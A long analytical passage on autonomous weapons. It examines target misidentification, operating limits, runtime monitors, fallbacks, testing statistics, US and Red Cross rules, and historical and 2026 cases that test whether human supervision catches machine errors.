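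Even so, appearance can provide some evidence, though how much varies by case. A long, thin object on someone's shoulder may be a rake or a rifle. A closer look will often settle which it is, but not always whether the person is a fighter, since some farmers carry rifles and soldiers carry shovels. People show that they intend to surrender through actions, such as dropping a weapon and raising their hands. Someone with raised arms in a single frame might also be waving or about to throw a grenade, so a drone would have to follow the person for several seconds. It would also need training examples of surrender, which are probably scarce. A fighter lying still may be wounded or taking aim. The outside of a building may not show what it is used for.

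There is a limit to how well any classifier can do in such cases. If it sees only the input x and must always answer,

lowest possible error rate = average over all inputs of [1 − highest P(y|x)]

Suppose 80 per cent of the motionless figures that look alike to a drone's camera are fighters taking aim and 20 per cent are wounded. Even the best possible classifier will be wrong about 20 per cent of them. This is aleatoric uncertainty, so more pictures of the same kind won't reduce it, but a longer look or a report from someone nearby might.

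Armies sometimes deliberately make visible evidence less reliable. According to a Human Rights Watch statement in Indymedia UK's *Human Rights Watch slams Saddam's dirty war tactics* (2003), Iraqi forces misused the red cross and red crescent emblems in 2003 and put military objects in hospitals and mosques. Witnesses also reported large numbers of soldiers in civilian clothes. A weapon that always spared the red crescent would have spared some military targets, but learning to treat the emblem as unreliable would have made it a danger to real hospitals.

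### The baby-milk factory

During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed a factory at Abu Ghurayb, near Baghdad. Iraq said the factory made infant formula, and the United States said it made biological weapons. The US Defense Intelligence Agency was more careful in its position paper of 6 February, *Biological Warfare (BW) Association of Abu Ghurayb "Infant Formula" Plant* (1991), which described the factory as a suspect site but "not a confirmed BW plant".

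The agency suspected the factory partly because of how it looked. It had barbed wire and guard towers, and in December 1990, with war approaching, Iraq began to camouflage it. The paper also mentions reports of 15 fermentors, which grow microorganisms, and of filters suited to containing dangerous ones. A copy that the DIA re-sent three days later accuses Iraq of placing formula around the plant for the cameras. It also notes that Nestlé, whose products appeared in the video, denied any connection with Iraq.

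By 22 March, the DIA had concluded that Iraq had never made formula or biological agents at the factory and had probably kept it as a backup. The released text, which is partly censored, lists large processing tanks, drying equipment and cold storage, which also have civilian uses, but no longer mentions the fermentors or filters.

People who had worked on the factory disagreed with the agency. The World Socialist Web Site's *Reader asks about US bombing of baby milk plant during Gulf war* (1998) collects press interviews from February 1991. A director of the French company that built the factory said it had produced infant formula and baby food. Two technicians from New Zealand, who had installed cheese-making equipment there in 1990, said the factory was civilian. The site is openly partisan, and the builder had an obvious interest in denying that it had supplied a weapons plant. The quoted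 denials also concern chemical weapons, while the accusation was about biological ones. But these witnesses had been inside the factory, and Rampton reports that the writer Mark Crispin Miller later reviewed the evidence and concluded that Iraq's version was correct.

The suspicion had some basis, because Iraq did have a secret biological weapons programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, judged that by the 1991 war Iraq had filled munitions with anthrax, botulinum and aflatoxin. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme only after a senior official defected in August 1995, according to Health.mil's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Biological Agent Exposure*.

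The agency's own list gives a rough idea of how often its suspicions were right. In April 1988 it suspected 16 sites. By March 1991 it had confirmed four and dropped 11, which left only the baby-milk factory unresolved. Based on the 15 resolved cases, a suspected site had about a 27 per cent chance of being confirmed. If fences, towers and camouflage were twice as common at weapons plants as at other suspected sites, seeing them at a site would raise the odds from 4:11 to 8:11, or a chance of about 42 per cent. The factor of two is a guess, but a government expecting air raids might well guard and camouflage an ordinary factory too.

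A network trained on aerial pictures of the four confirmed sites could easily have learned to treat fences and towers as signs of weapons, and might have classified Abu Ghurayb as a weapons site with very high confidence. The evidence that could have corrected it was in company records and technicians' memories. Human analysts had more than pictures to work with and still could not settle the question in three years.

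The February paper says that Iraq could have made the factory "obviously civilian", which might have changed the agency's judgement. But a government hiding a weapons plant would have the same reason to make it look civilian. Once both sides know what the observer is looking for, a civilian appearance is weaker evidence that a site is civilian.

### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Machines without learned perception can also misjudge a situation. In March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts the official findings. The Patriot's computer, which classified targets by rules, mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The soldiers fired in self-defence on the computer's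 recommendation.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. The British investigation found that they therefore lacked "the widest possible 'picture' of the airspace around them". The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft also failed, either on the jet or at the battery. If the crew had had their communications equipment or a working identification system, they might have realised that the contact was friendly.

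The Americans had also prepared for a different kind of war, with missile attacks heavy enough to justify letting the batteries act largely by themselves. According to a Pentagon advisory board, the first 30 days brought nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft flights. If the computer mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, there would be about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the missile alarms would be friendly aircraft. With 900 real missiles, the same four errors would have made up less than half a per cent of the alarms. Many flights never came near a Patriot, so these figures only illustrate the effect. The same shift in frequencies makes a truck classifier unreliable on a mostly civilian road, and it affects classifiers written by hand as well as trained ones.

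A person made the final decision to fire, so the Patriot case was not an unsupervised attack, but it shows that missing equipment and outdated assumptions can cause poor situational awareness, as machine learning can. A system able to judge its own awareness would have treated the missing equipment as a reason for doubt.

The US Army later required crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but crews still typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. This rule might not have saved the Tornado, because it depends on the computer's classification, and the computer had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile.

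### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians at or near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators say the drone's onboard software chose the target. Most of what is publicly known comes from an article that *The New York Times* published on 24 August, which other outlets have summarised.

Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) lists the evidence for the drone's autonomy. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Drones of this type, called Molniya, had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside them, holding terrain images for navigation and code showing which objects the drones had been trained to recognise. According to the investigators, an operator programs a drone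 to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and the software picks the final target when the drone arrives.

The recognition code is the best evidence that the software selected targets, and Ukrainian officials are the source for what the code contained. The lack of an antenna suggests that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone that flies to preset coordinates needs no antenna either. The computer could have been there only to match the ground below to the stored images.

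It is also unclear which drones the investigators recovered the software from. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found the readable software "inside the wreckage". But Tu.no attributes the data to drones that had not exploded, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the *Times* article. It is reasonable to assume that similar drones in the same campaign ran similar software, but that is an inference.

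The accounts differ about what the drone hit. РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* reported on the day of the attack that a strike on the petrol station had killed two people and wounded nine. ZN.ua's *Дрон із системою штучного інтелекту самостійно обрав ціль* also describes a hit on the station. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) give more detailed accounts.

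| Account | What the drone aimed at | What it hit |
|---|---|---|
| ZN.ua | No specific object named | The petrol station |
| CNN Brasil | Probably the station's propane tanks | A wall, before reaching its target |
| The Insider | A target at the station; trained to recognise propane tanks | Exploded near the station after failing to get round a building |
| Tu.no | The station; able to recognise propane tanks | A wall; debris killed the three people |

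The versions are easy to reconcile if the drone was attacking the station and hit a wall next to it. In that case, the deaths do not show that the software misidentified anything. It may have recognised the propane tanks correctly and then failed to fly around a building, which is a failure of navigation or planning. It might also have failed to detect the wall, but no account gives evidence of that. A human pilot could have hit the same wall. If everything had worked as intended, the drone would have struck a propane tank at a petrol station, which could have killed more people. The operators who sent it there were responsible for that danger.

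If the investigators are right, people chose the petrol station in this strike, but the drone's software chose the object to attack, and nobody could have called the drone off because it had no antenna. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop.

Such flights were no longer rare by then. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new drones might evade conventional detectors. Ukraine is also testing weapons that select their own targets. The tests are taking place in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Meduza reports no known deaths from them.

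To find out whether misperception played a part on 6 July, investigators would need the drone's last video frames and the software's labels for what they showed. A drone that explodes is likely to destroy these records, though one that lands intact may preserve them.

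## Operating limits, fallback and testing

An army that cannot rely on a weapon to detect its own mistakes can still set operating limits for it. These are the stated conditions, such as place, time, weather and type of target, in which the army has approved the weapon for use. Good limits keep the weapon out of situations it handles badly, so its inability to recognise those situations matters less. But something has to enforce the limits after launch, and the weapon needs a safe fallback for when it reaches one.

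### Limits a machine can measure

The National Academies describe a driver-assistance system designed only for motorways, in daylight and good weather. The car can get its position from GPS, but it has to detect fog from camera images, and the software that interprets them makes mistakes. If it misses the fog, the car keeps driving in conditions the system wasn't designed for.

A weapon's limits divide in the same way. A few lines of ordinary code can compare position, time and altitude with stored values. But the weapon has to perceive whether there are "no civilians within 50 metres", so checking this limit depends on the same kind of network whose errors the limit was supposed to contain.

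To train a detector for such conditions, engineers try to "surround" the permitted situations with examples of every way of leaving them. They can collect pictures of dusk, night and tunnels if the system is limited to daylight, but if it is limited to areas without civilians, they would need pictures of people in cars, under tarpaulins and behind walls, and those behind walls would not be visible. The National Academies point out that new kinds of object also appear inside the limits. For example, a combine harvester can drive into the permitted area at the permitted time.

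Limits on position are easier to enforce, but an enemy can jam or falsify the satellite signals a drone uses to locate itself. The drone can fall back on its motion sensors, whose errors grow with time. If its estimated position drifts by a kilometre an hour, it could be 200 metres off after 12 minutes, so by then its software should turn it back 200 metres before the boundary.

Armies can sometimes replace a condition that a weapon must perceive with one it can measure. Suppose a person confirms that an area is empty just before launch, and groups of civilians then arrive at random, at an average rate of r per square kilometre per hour. The chance that an area of A square kilometres is still empty after t hours is

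exp(−r × A × t)

If an average of 0.1 civilians enter each square kilometre per hour, the chance that an area of one square kilometre is still free of civilians is 99 per cent after six minutes, 90 per cent after an hour and 55 per cent after six hours. For four square kilometres, it is 67 per cent after an hour. A short time limit and a small area therefore protect civilians even if the weapon can't detect them. But this protection depends on the first check having correctly found the area empty, and civilians in a war don't arrive at a steady rate, since a whole village may flee down the same road within minutes.

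### A simple program that takes over

A runtime monitor is software that checks whether a running system is still within set conditions. In the most dependable design, called the Simplex architecture, the monitor can switch control from a learned program to a much simpler one. Engineers verify the simpler program by proving or exhaustively checking that it does what it should.

Suppose a drone must never fly below 100 metres, and a learned planner is steering it downwards at 20 metres a second. The backup program needs half a second to react and can then slow the descent by 5 metres a second every second. Before the drone stops descending, it loses

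20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The monitor must therefore take over at 150 metres or higher. The drone will then stay above 100 metres whatever the learned planner does, provided that the monitor checks often enough and the altimeter and motors work. Nobody has to verify the planner itself, which is useful because existing proof methods do not scale to large networks, according to the National Academies. American F-16 fighters carry a related system that pulls the aircraft up when the pilot is about to fly into the ground.

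This guarantee is hard to extend to the choice of target. The monitor would need a simple, verified test for whether an object is a tank, and if engineers could write one, they would not need the network. They can write partial tests, such as a rule that vetoes any "tank" that is two metres long or moving at 200 kilometres an hour. Such a rule would prevent some absurd mistakes, but it would not exclude a harvester, which is about as long as a tank and moves at a plausible speed.

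The monitor also has to be learned for anything that simple rules can't express. The National Academies recommend that each learned component have its own novelty detector, but a learned monitor also makes mistakes. Adding a second monitor helps less in war, where the two are likely to fail together.

### What a weapon can do instead of attacking

A fallback is what a system does when it finds, or is told, that it cannot continue safely. For a car, this usually means stopping, although the Cruise car showed that the wrong fallback can injure someone. Weapons have more options, depending on how they fly and how much time they have.

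| System | Possible fallback | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Stop, or pull over | May block traffic or move when it should stay put |
| Circling drone | Break off the dive, circle again or fly home | Uses battery, and the enemy may follow it home |
| Long-range missile | Divert to a preset crash site or self-destruct | Debris falls somewhere |
| Short-range missile | Self-destruct | Only seconds to decide |
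| Ship or air-defence battery | Hold fire | An incoming weapon may hit |

Lohn doubts that detecting unfamiliar inputs is enough, because many systems have no safe way to stop. A car without a steering wheel, for example, can't hand control to a sleeping passenger. Lohn applies the same reasoning to military systems cut off from communications, but that seems too pessimistic for attack drones, which are easier to make safe in this respect than cars in moving traffic. A drone that is unsure whether it sees a tank or a harvester can leave without hurting anyone, even if its radio doesn't work.

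A weapon also has options between attacking and giving up. The National Academies suggest that a car unable to identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, turn up its headlights at night, and keep well away from anything unfamiliar that might move. A drone could similarly circle to get another view, or attack only targets with no buildings nearby.

These options help only if something triggers them. A drone that classifies a harvester as a tank with 99 per cent confidence will not be prompted to circle again. Fallbacks also have a military drawback, since every aborted attack may let a real tank escape. A unit that loses too many targets this way, especially to false alarms, will want to loosen the settings.

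### When holding fire is dangerous

Neither firing nor holding fire is a safe default for a machine that defends a ship. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The ship did not fire at them, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988, also in the Gulf, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that the cruiser's crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. People made the decisions in both cases, but a machine in the same role would also have to choose between firing and holding fire.

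It also has little time. A missile flying at 300 metres a second arrives 67 seconds after radar first detects it 20 kilometres away. Checking again might use up a quarter of that time, and asking a distant headquarters could take all of it.

An automatic rule against firing at anything unfamiliar would also be easy to exploit. Attackers could change a missile's shape or flight path until the defence no longer recognised it. Firing at unfamiliar objects instead could bring down an airliner that is flying unusually because it is in trouble.

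Tight operating limits can make up for some of these weaknesses. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision. Over open sea, a fast object heading straight for a ship at very low altitude is almost certainly a missile, and a simple rule based on radar measurements can identify it. The same rule would have been much less reliable near the busy air route where the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner. The Red Cross warns that the limits on where militaries use these weapons and against which targets are loosening.

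### What trials can prove

Suppose a weapon has an unknown failure rate p and gets through n independent trials without failing. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent confidence limit on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1 per cent. With one failure, the same limit would require about 473 trials.

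Safety standards for critical equipment usually demand more. Lohn lists approximate failure rates for equipment that operates only occasionally, at each of the four levels of IEC 61508, a standard used across many industries. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to each rate.

| Safety level | Tolerated failures per use | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
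| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Kalra and Paddock made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars had no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

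Waymo's record of more than 100 million miles shows that a large fleet can cover such distances. But its robotaxis drove most of those miles after their release, while carrying passengers. A military that wanted similar evidence before fielding a weapon would have to gather it in tests. Engineers can fly the drones with the cameras running and record what the software would have attacked, without having to detonate them each time.

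The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent. If a team flies 300 missions over the same ten scenes, it may have closer to ten independent trials than 300, and ten trials without a failure allow a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

The trials also don't measure how the weapon performs in conditions that the team left out. If 5 per cent of the situations in a war are of a kind missing from the tests, and the weapon might fail in all of them, the upper limit on its overall failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. Running a hundred times as many trials of the same kind would lower that limit only to about 5 per cent.

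Lohn suggests grading test inputs by how unfamiliar they are and estimating how often each grade will occur in use. In the made-up example below, a war makes very unfamiliar inputs ten times as common as in peacetime exercises.

| Input | Failure rate | Share in peacetime | Share in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1% | 95% | 86% |
| Somewhat unfamiliar | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Very unfamiliar | 40% | 1% | 10% |
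| Overall failure rate | | 1.6% | 5.1% |

The overall failure rate more than triples, even though the weapon has not changed. Reporting test results this way is better than giving a single average, but someone still has to guess the values in the last column.

The more decisions a system makes per hour, the more accurate each one has to be. Lohn calculates that a program that classifies ten images a second would need to be 99.999997 per cent accurate to meet the least demanding aviation target, one failure in 1,000 hours. That somewhat overstates the difficulty, because a wrong label in one frame rarely causes an accident by itself. Lohn also notes that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently.

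The National Academies say that a system in an open world has to keep detecting new kinds of object, collecting examples of them and retraining. Each retraining changes the network, so 300 successes by the old version are only weak evidence about the new one. Engineers can rerun recorded tests within hours, but new test flights take longer. A military at war would have to choose between a well-tested network that is out of date and a current one that has had little testing.

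### When nobody can read the code

Safety reviewers can read the code of ordinary weapons software, so they don't rely on trials alone. In *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, Nagy and Miller (2021) explain that the US military's safety standard requires a thorough code check for any function rated as critical, but they call such a check impractical for learned functions. They count at least 465 combinations of weapon function and cause of failure that reviewers would have to consider, such as a ship downloading a training-data update over a poor connection and nobody noticing that it arrived corrupted.

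Nagy and Miller propose involving a person in the learned function. In their example, a delivery robot's operator can confirm the recipient, abort the delivery or switch from a learned method to a traditional one. With a person involved, the function gets a lower criticality rating and no longer needs the code check.

This can make a system safer if the person has the time and information to catch mistakes. But the network is no more reliable, and the reviewers still haven't checked it. An unsupervised weapon can't use this solution, since it has no person to lower the rating. Lohn explains that car makers' standards similarly require less of a component if a driver can easily control the consequences of its failure, so the requirements rise as the driver's role shrinks.

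### Simulators, test ranges and real streets

In simulation, a military can fly a million missions overnight, including missions with children near the target that nobody would stage in reality. Engineers can also change one thing at a time, such as the angle of the sun, to find exactly where a network starts to fail. The National Academies accept that simulated data are often necessary for rare and dangerous situations, but warn that they can differ from real-world data. A million simulated flights without a failure put the failure rate in the simulator below about three in a million, but give no upper limit on how often the real world contains something the programmers left out.

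Cummings argues that militaries need physical test ranges, and that no system that learns from data can be ready for use after simulation alone. The evidence comes from 2023 California data on self-driving car crashes. Designers had anticipated only two of the four categories of crash, missed detections and planning mistakes, which together accounted for 17 per cent of the crashes. The other two, braking for obstacles that weren't there and mishandling other people's unexpected actions, became apparent only once the cars were on real roads.

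This is a strong argument against relying on simulators, but a weaker one for using test ranges. Those surprises happened on public streets, among people who were not part of any test, whereas a range, like a simulator, contains what its builders put there. A range does have real dust, glare and faulty sensors, so it should reveal failures that come from physics and hardware, but it will be worse at revealing those caused by what people do in a war.

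A military could test targeting software in more realistic conditions by running it on drones that people are flying in combat, without letting it fire, and comparing its choices with the operators'. That would provide many trials against a real enemy. But operators don't always choose correctly, and they would steer the drones towards situations that people had already judged worth checking.

Testers can also look for specific weaknesses, which takes fewer trials than measuring a failure rate. The National Academies recommend changing the backgrounds of test pictures to check for shortcuts, and having a team separate from the developers collect the test data. Such a team could have exposed the tank detector's reliance on mud by photographing a single tank on grass.

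### What American rules require

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. Weapons must complete their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must break off or ask an operator for further instructions. The directive does not ban unsupervised weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

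That last rule combines operating limits with a fallback. A clock and a position sensor can enforce it, so it should work fairly well against a drone that leaves its area or operates for too long. It does little to stop a drone from attacking the wrong vehicle within the permitted time and area. The directive also sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of trials.

Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before fielding. The directive exempts some types, including supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help with these decisions, but no major new limits. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own announcement,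 also described the core of the policy as unchanged.

A revision may have replaced parts of this text. A presidential memorandum ordered an update by 3 September 2026. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* also describes an earlier order that required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models and implied that the department would reconsider its previous restraints.

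Testing rules also need people to carry them out. Cummings says the United States has significantly reduced its workforce for testing AI, but gives no figures. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff by about half. That office covers weapons of every kind, so the cut doesn't show how many AI specialists left. A congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow its guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects surveyed included software for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

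### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding international rules on autonomous weapons. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes to ban those that are unpredictable and those that target people directly. It would limit the others by type of target and by the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

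A machine can measure the limits on area and duration, which also keep a commander's knowledge of the area from going out of date. The limit on targets is more complicated. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use before a weapon strikes it. A camera can't distinguish between the bus's two uses, but a tank is a military object wherever it goes.

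The restriction would remove many of the hardest judgements, though not the risk that a weapon mistakes a harvester for a tank. Under the proposed ban on targeting people, weapons would not need to recognise surrender. Together, these rules would forbid many attacks that armies want to make, such as those on soldiers on foot or on pickup trucks full of fighters. Other countries would also struggle to check compliance, because limits on area and duration are software settings that a unit could change in minutes.

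States have accepted only part of this. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS called for limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. It also asked states to ensure that people can deactivate the weapons in time or that the weapons can destroy or disable themselves, and to prevent learning during a mission from significantly changing the mission's parameters. By August 2026, according to the ICRC, the draft no longer restricted the weapons to objects that are military by nature, and it did not ban targeting people. It did require testing in realistic and varied conditions, and target selection that is "adequately" predictable and reliable, which could mean 300 successful trials or 30,000.

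### The decision of November 2026

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord on these weapons by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting to negotiate a rulebook, but the conference did not agree to that. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

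The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both descriptions are defensible. States now have a deadline and a detailed draft to work from, which they lacked for most of the past decade. But the talks take place under a convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a limit on weapons it is already building.

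## Does poor self-assessment make unsupervised weapons unsafe?

The technical case against unsupervised weapons makes five claims:

1. These weapons will meet situations outside their training.
2. In some of those situations, they will choose the wrong target.
3. They will often fail to recognise that anything is wrong.
4. Without supervision, nobody else will stop them in time.
5. The harm is grave, and operating limits and testing do not reduce it enough.

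The first four claims multiply together:

expected wrongful attacks = N × u × f × m × s

Here N is the number of flights and u is the share of them that meet an unfamiliar situation. The chance that the software then picks a wrong target is f, the chance that the weapon attacks anyway is m, and the chance that nobody stops it is s. Suppose an army makes 10,000 flights, with made-up values of u = 0.1, f = 0.3 and m = 0.6. Without supervision, s is 1 and the army should expect 180 wrongful attacks. A supervisor who stopped nine in ten of them would cut that to 18.

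Poor self-assessment affects only m. If a weapon always detected when it did not understand a situation and held fire, m would be zero and it would make no mistakes of this kind, however bad its perception was. If its perception almost never failed, it would need very little self-assessment. So poor self-assessment alone does not make a weapon unsafe, and much depends on how well the rest of the system works.

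### Unfamiliar, wrong and unaware

Defenders of unsupervised weapons can dispute the first claim by pointing to operating limits. A weapon used only over open sea, for a few minutes at a time, against fast, low-flying objects may encounter almost nothing unfamiliar. This argument is good for such weapons but poor for a drone that hunts trucks near a town, where unfamiliar things also appear inside the permitted area.

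Defenders can respond to the second claim by saying that the failures are shrinking. Large models now handle some strange pictures as well as people do, so f has probably fallen a lot since 2020. But a small drone can't carry the largest models, and better image recognition doesn't help when a column of pickup trucks looks the same as before but now carries families.

Strong technical evidence supports the third claim, but a practical objection is that a weapon doesn't need to detect when its judgments are unreliable if its makers let it attack only a few types of target, and only at very high confidence.

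This would prevent many mistakes, but only to the extent that the system is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and nobody can rely on that in unfamiliar scenes. The word "often" in the third claim therefore seems right, but nobody can give a value for m in situations that nobody has thought of.

### What supervisors catch

The fourth claim is true almost by definition, but one could object that supervisors catch so little that losing them hardly matters. The computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum and the former naval officer Jonathan Panter take roughly this view in *AI Weapons and the Dangerous Illusion of Human Control*, a 2024 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. In a passage that Cummings quotes, they write that human control is "often more nominal than real", and they want militaries to let AI work "without excessive human intervention when the shooting starts". That wording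 leaves room for human involvement earlier, in design, testing and training.

Cummings dismisses such writers as pundits with no technical background in AI, but Elbaum is a professor of computer science. The two sides are closer on the weakness of supervision than the tone suggests. Cummings also expects human operators who face a flood of false information under time pressure to fail because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendation without question. Poor self-assessment makes this worse, because an operator whose screen shows "tank, 99 per cent" over a combine harvester has no particular reason to check.

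Two cases from the 2026 war with Iran show what can happen when people are in charge. In the first, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. An analyst had wrongly identified the cargo as components related to nuclear weapons, according to a CNN story that cites four anonymous sources and is relayed in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the analyst had used a chatbot to assess the intelligence. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one source believed the affair "almost started a war".

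Although people accepted a false report in this case, human involvement also stopped the operation. A boarding takes time to prepare and involves many people, whereas an unsupervised weapon sent after the ship because of the same report might have left no time to stop it. CNN's story does not explain how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error was discovered, so it is unclear which check worked. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question their data. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

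In the second case, nobody caught the error. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline names only AI, which those findings don't support. When it was published, the Pentagon had not released the review, although members of Congress had demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

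The school was one of 1,000 targets that American forces struck that day with the help of the Maven Smart System, command software made by Palantir. If an analyst takes three hours to check a target, checking 1,000 takes 3,000 hours, or 375 eight-hour shifts. Analysts had probably vetted some of the targets long before, but those checks would be of little use where the information had since gone out of date.

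The Minab strike is closer to the example of the ammunition store where villagers are now sheltering, although it was not an attack by an autonomous weapon and there is no sign that an unfamiliar scene confused any software. A person who reviews a target using the same outdated picture as the software will usually confirm the software's mistake. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

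Keating reports that Palantir has since upgraded the system to check the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This is a crude form of self-assessment, but it addresses the right problem. Better perception on the missile might also have helped. If a missile could recognise a playground full of children and turn away, its software would only cancel attacks that people had chosen, and most of its errors would let a target escape instead of killing someone.

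Sometimes supervision is only nominal. Keating cites a report in *+972 Magazine* that early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified Hamas targets and was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. If staff approve 1,000 of its choices without checking them, up to 100 will be mistakes.

The usual counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of an American missile launch to be false and did not alert his superiors. Petrov had a reason for doubt that did not come from the computer, since a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no outside information. A person can also understand the problem but be unable to act in time. Cummings describes how the US Air Force lost an MQ-9 drone in 2023 after a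 Russian jet dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller, while time delays prevented the remote crew from intervening.

Elbaum and Panter are therefore right that a person's approval is a weak safeguard by itself. But these cases suggest that supervisors can catch serious errors when they have time and a source of information other than the machine. That is a reason to provide both, where the fighting allows it, before concluding that supervisors are no use.

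### Better than which human?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued that robots should be judged against real soldiers, who get frightened, tired and angry. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until the target is certain. Arkin thinks that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than people do, and that this would save civilians even if the robots were far from perfect. Arkin has also proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against coded rules and blocks the ones that break them. These claims are about future machines in limited missions, and Arkin does not say that today's weapons are good enough.

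The governor would have to rely on the robot's perception for its facts. If the camera software mistakes a harvester for a tank, a rule that permits attacks on tanks will permit an attack on the harvester. A robot's ability to wait is also useful only if it has some way to detect when its identification is still uncertain.

Arkin is right about real soldiers, though. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, the snipers reported movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, but it fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

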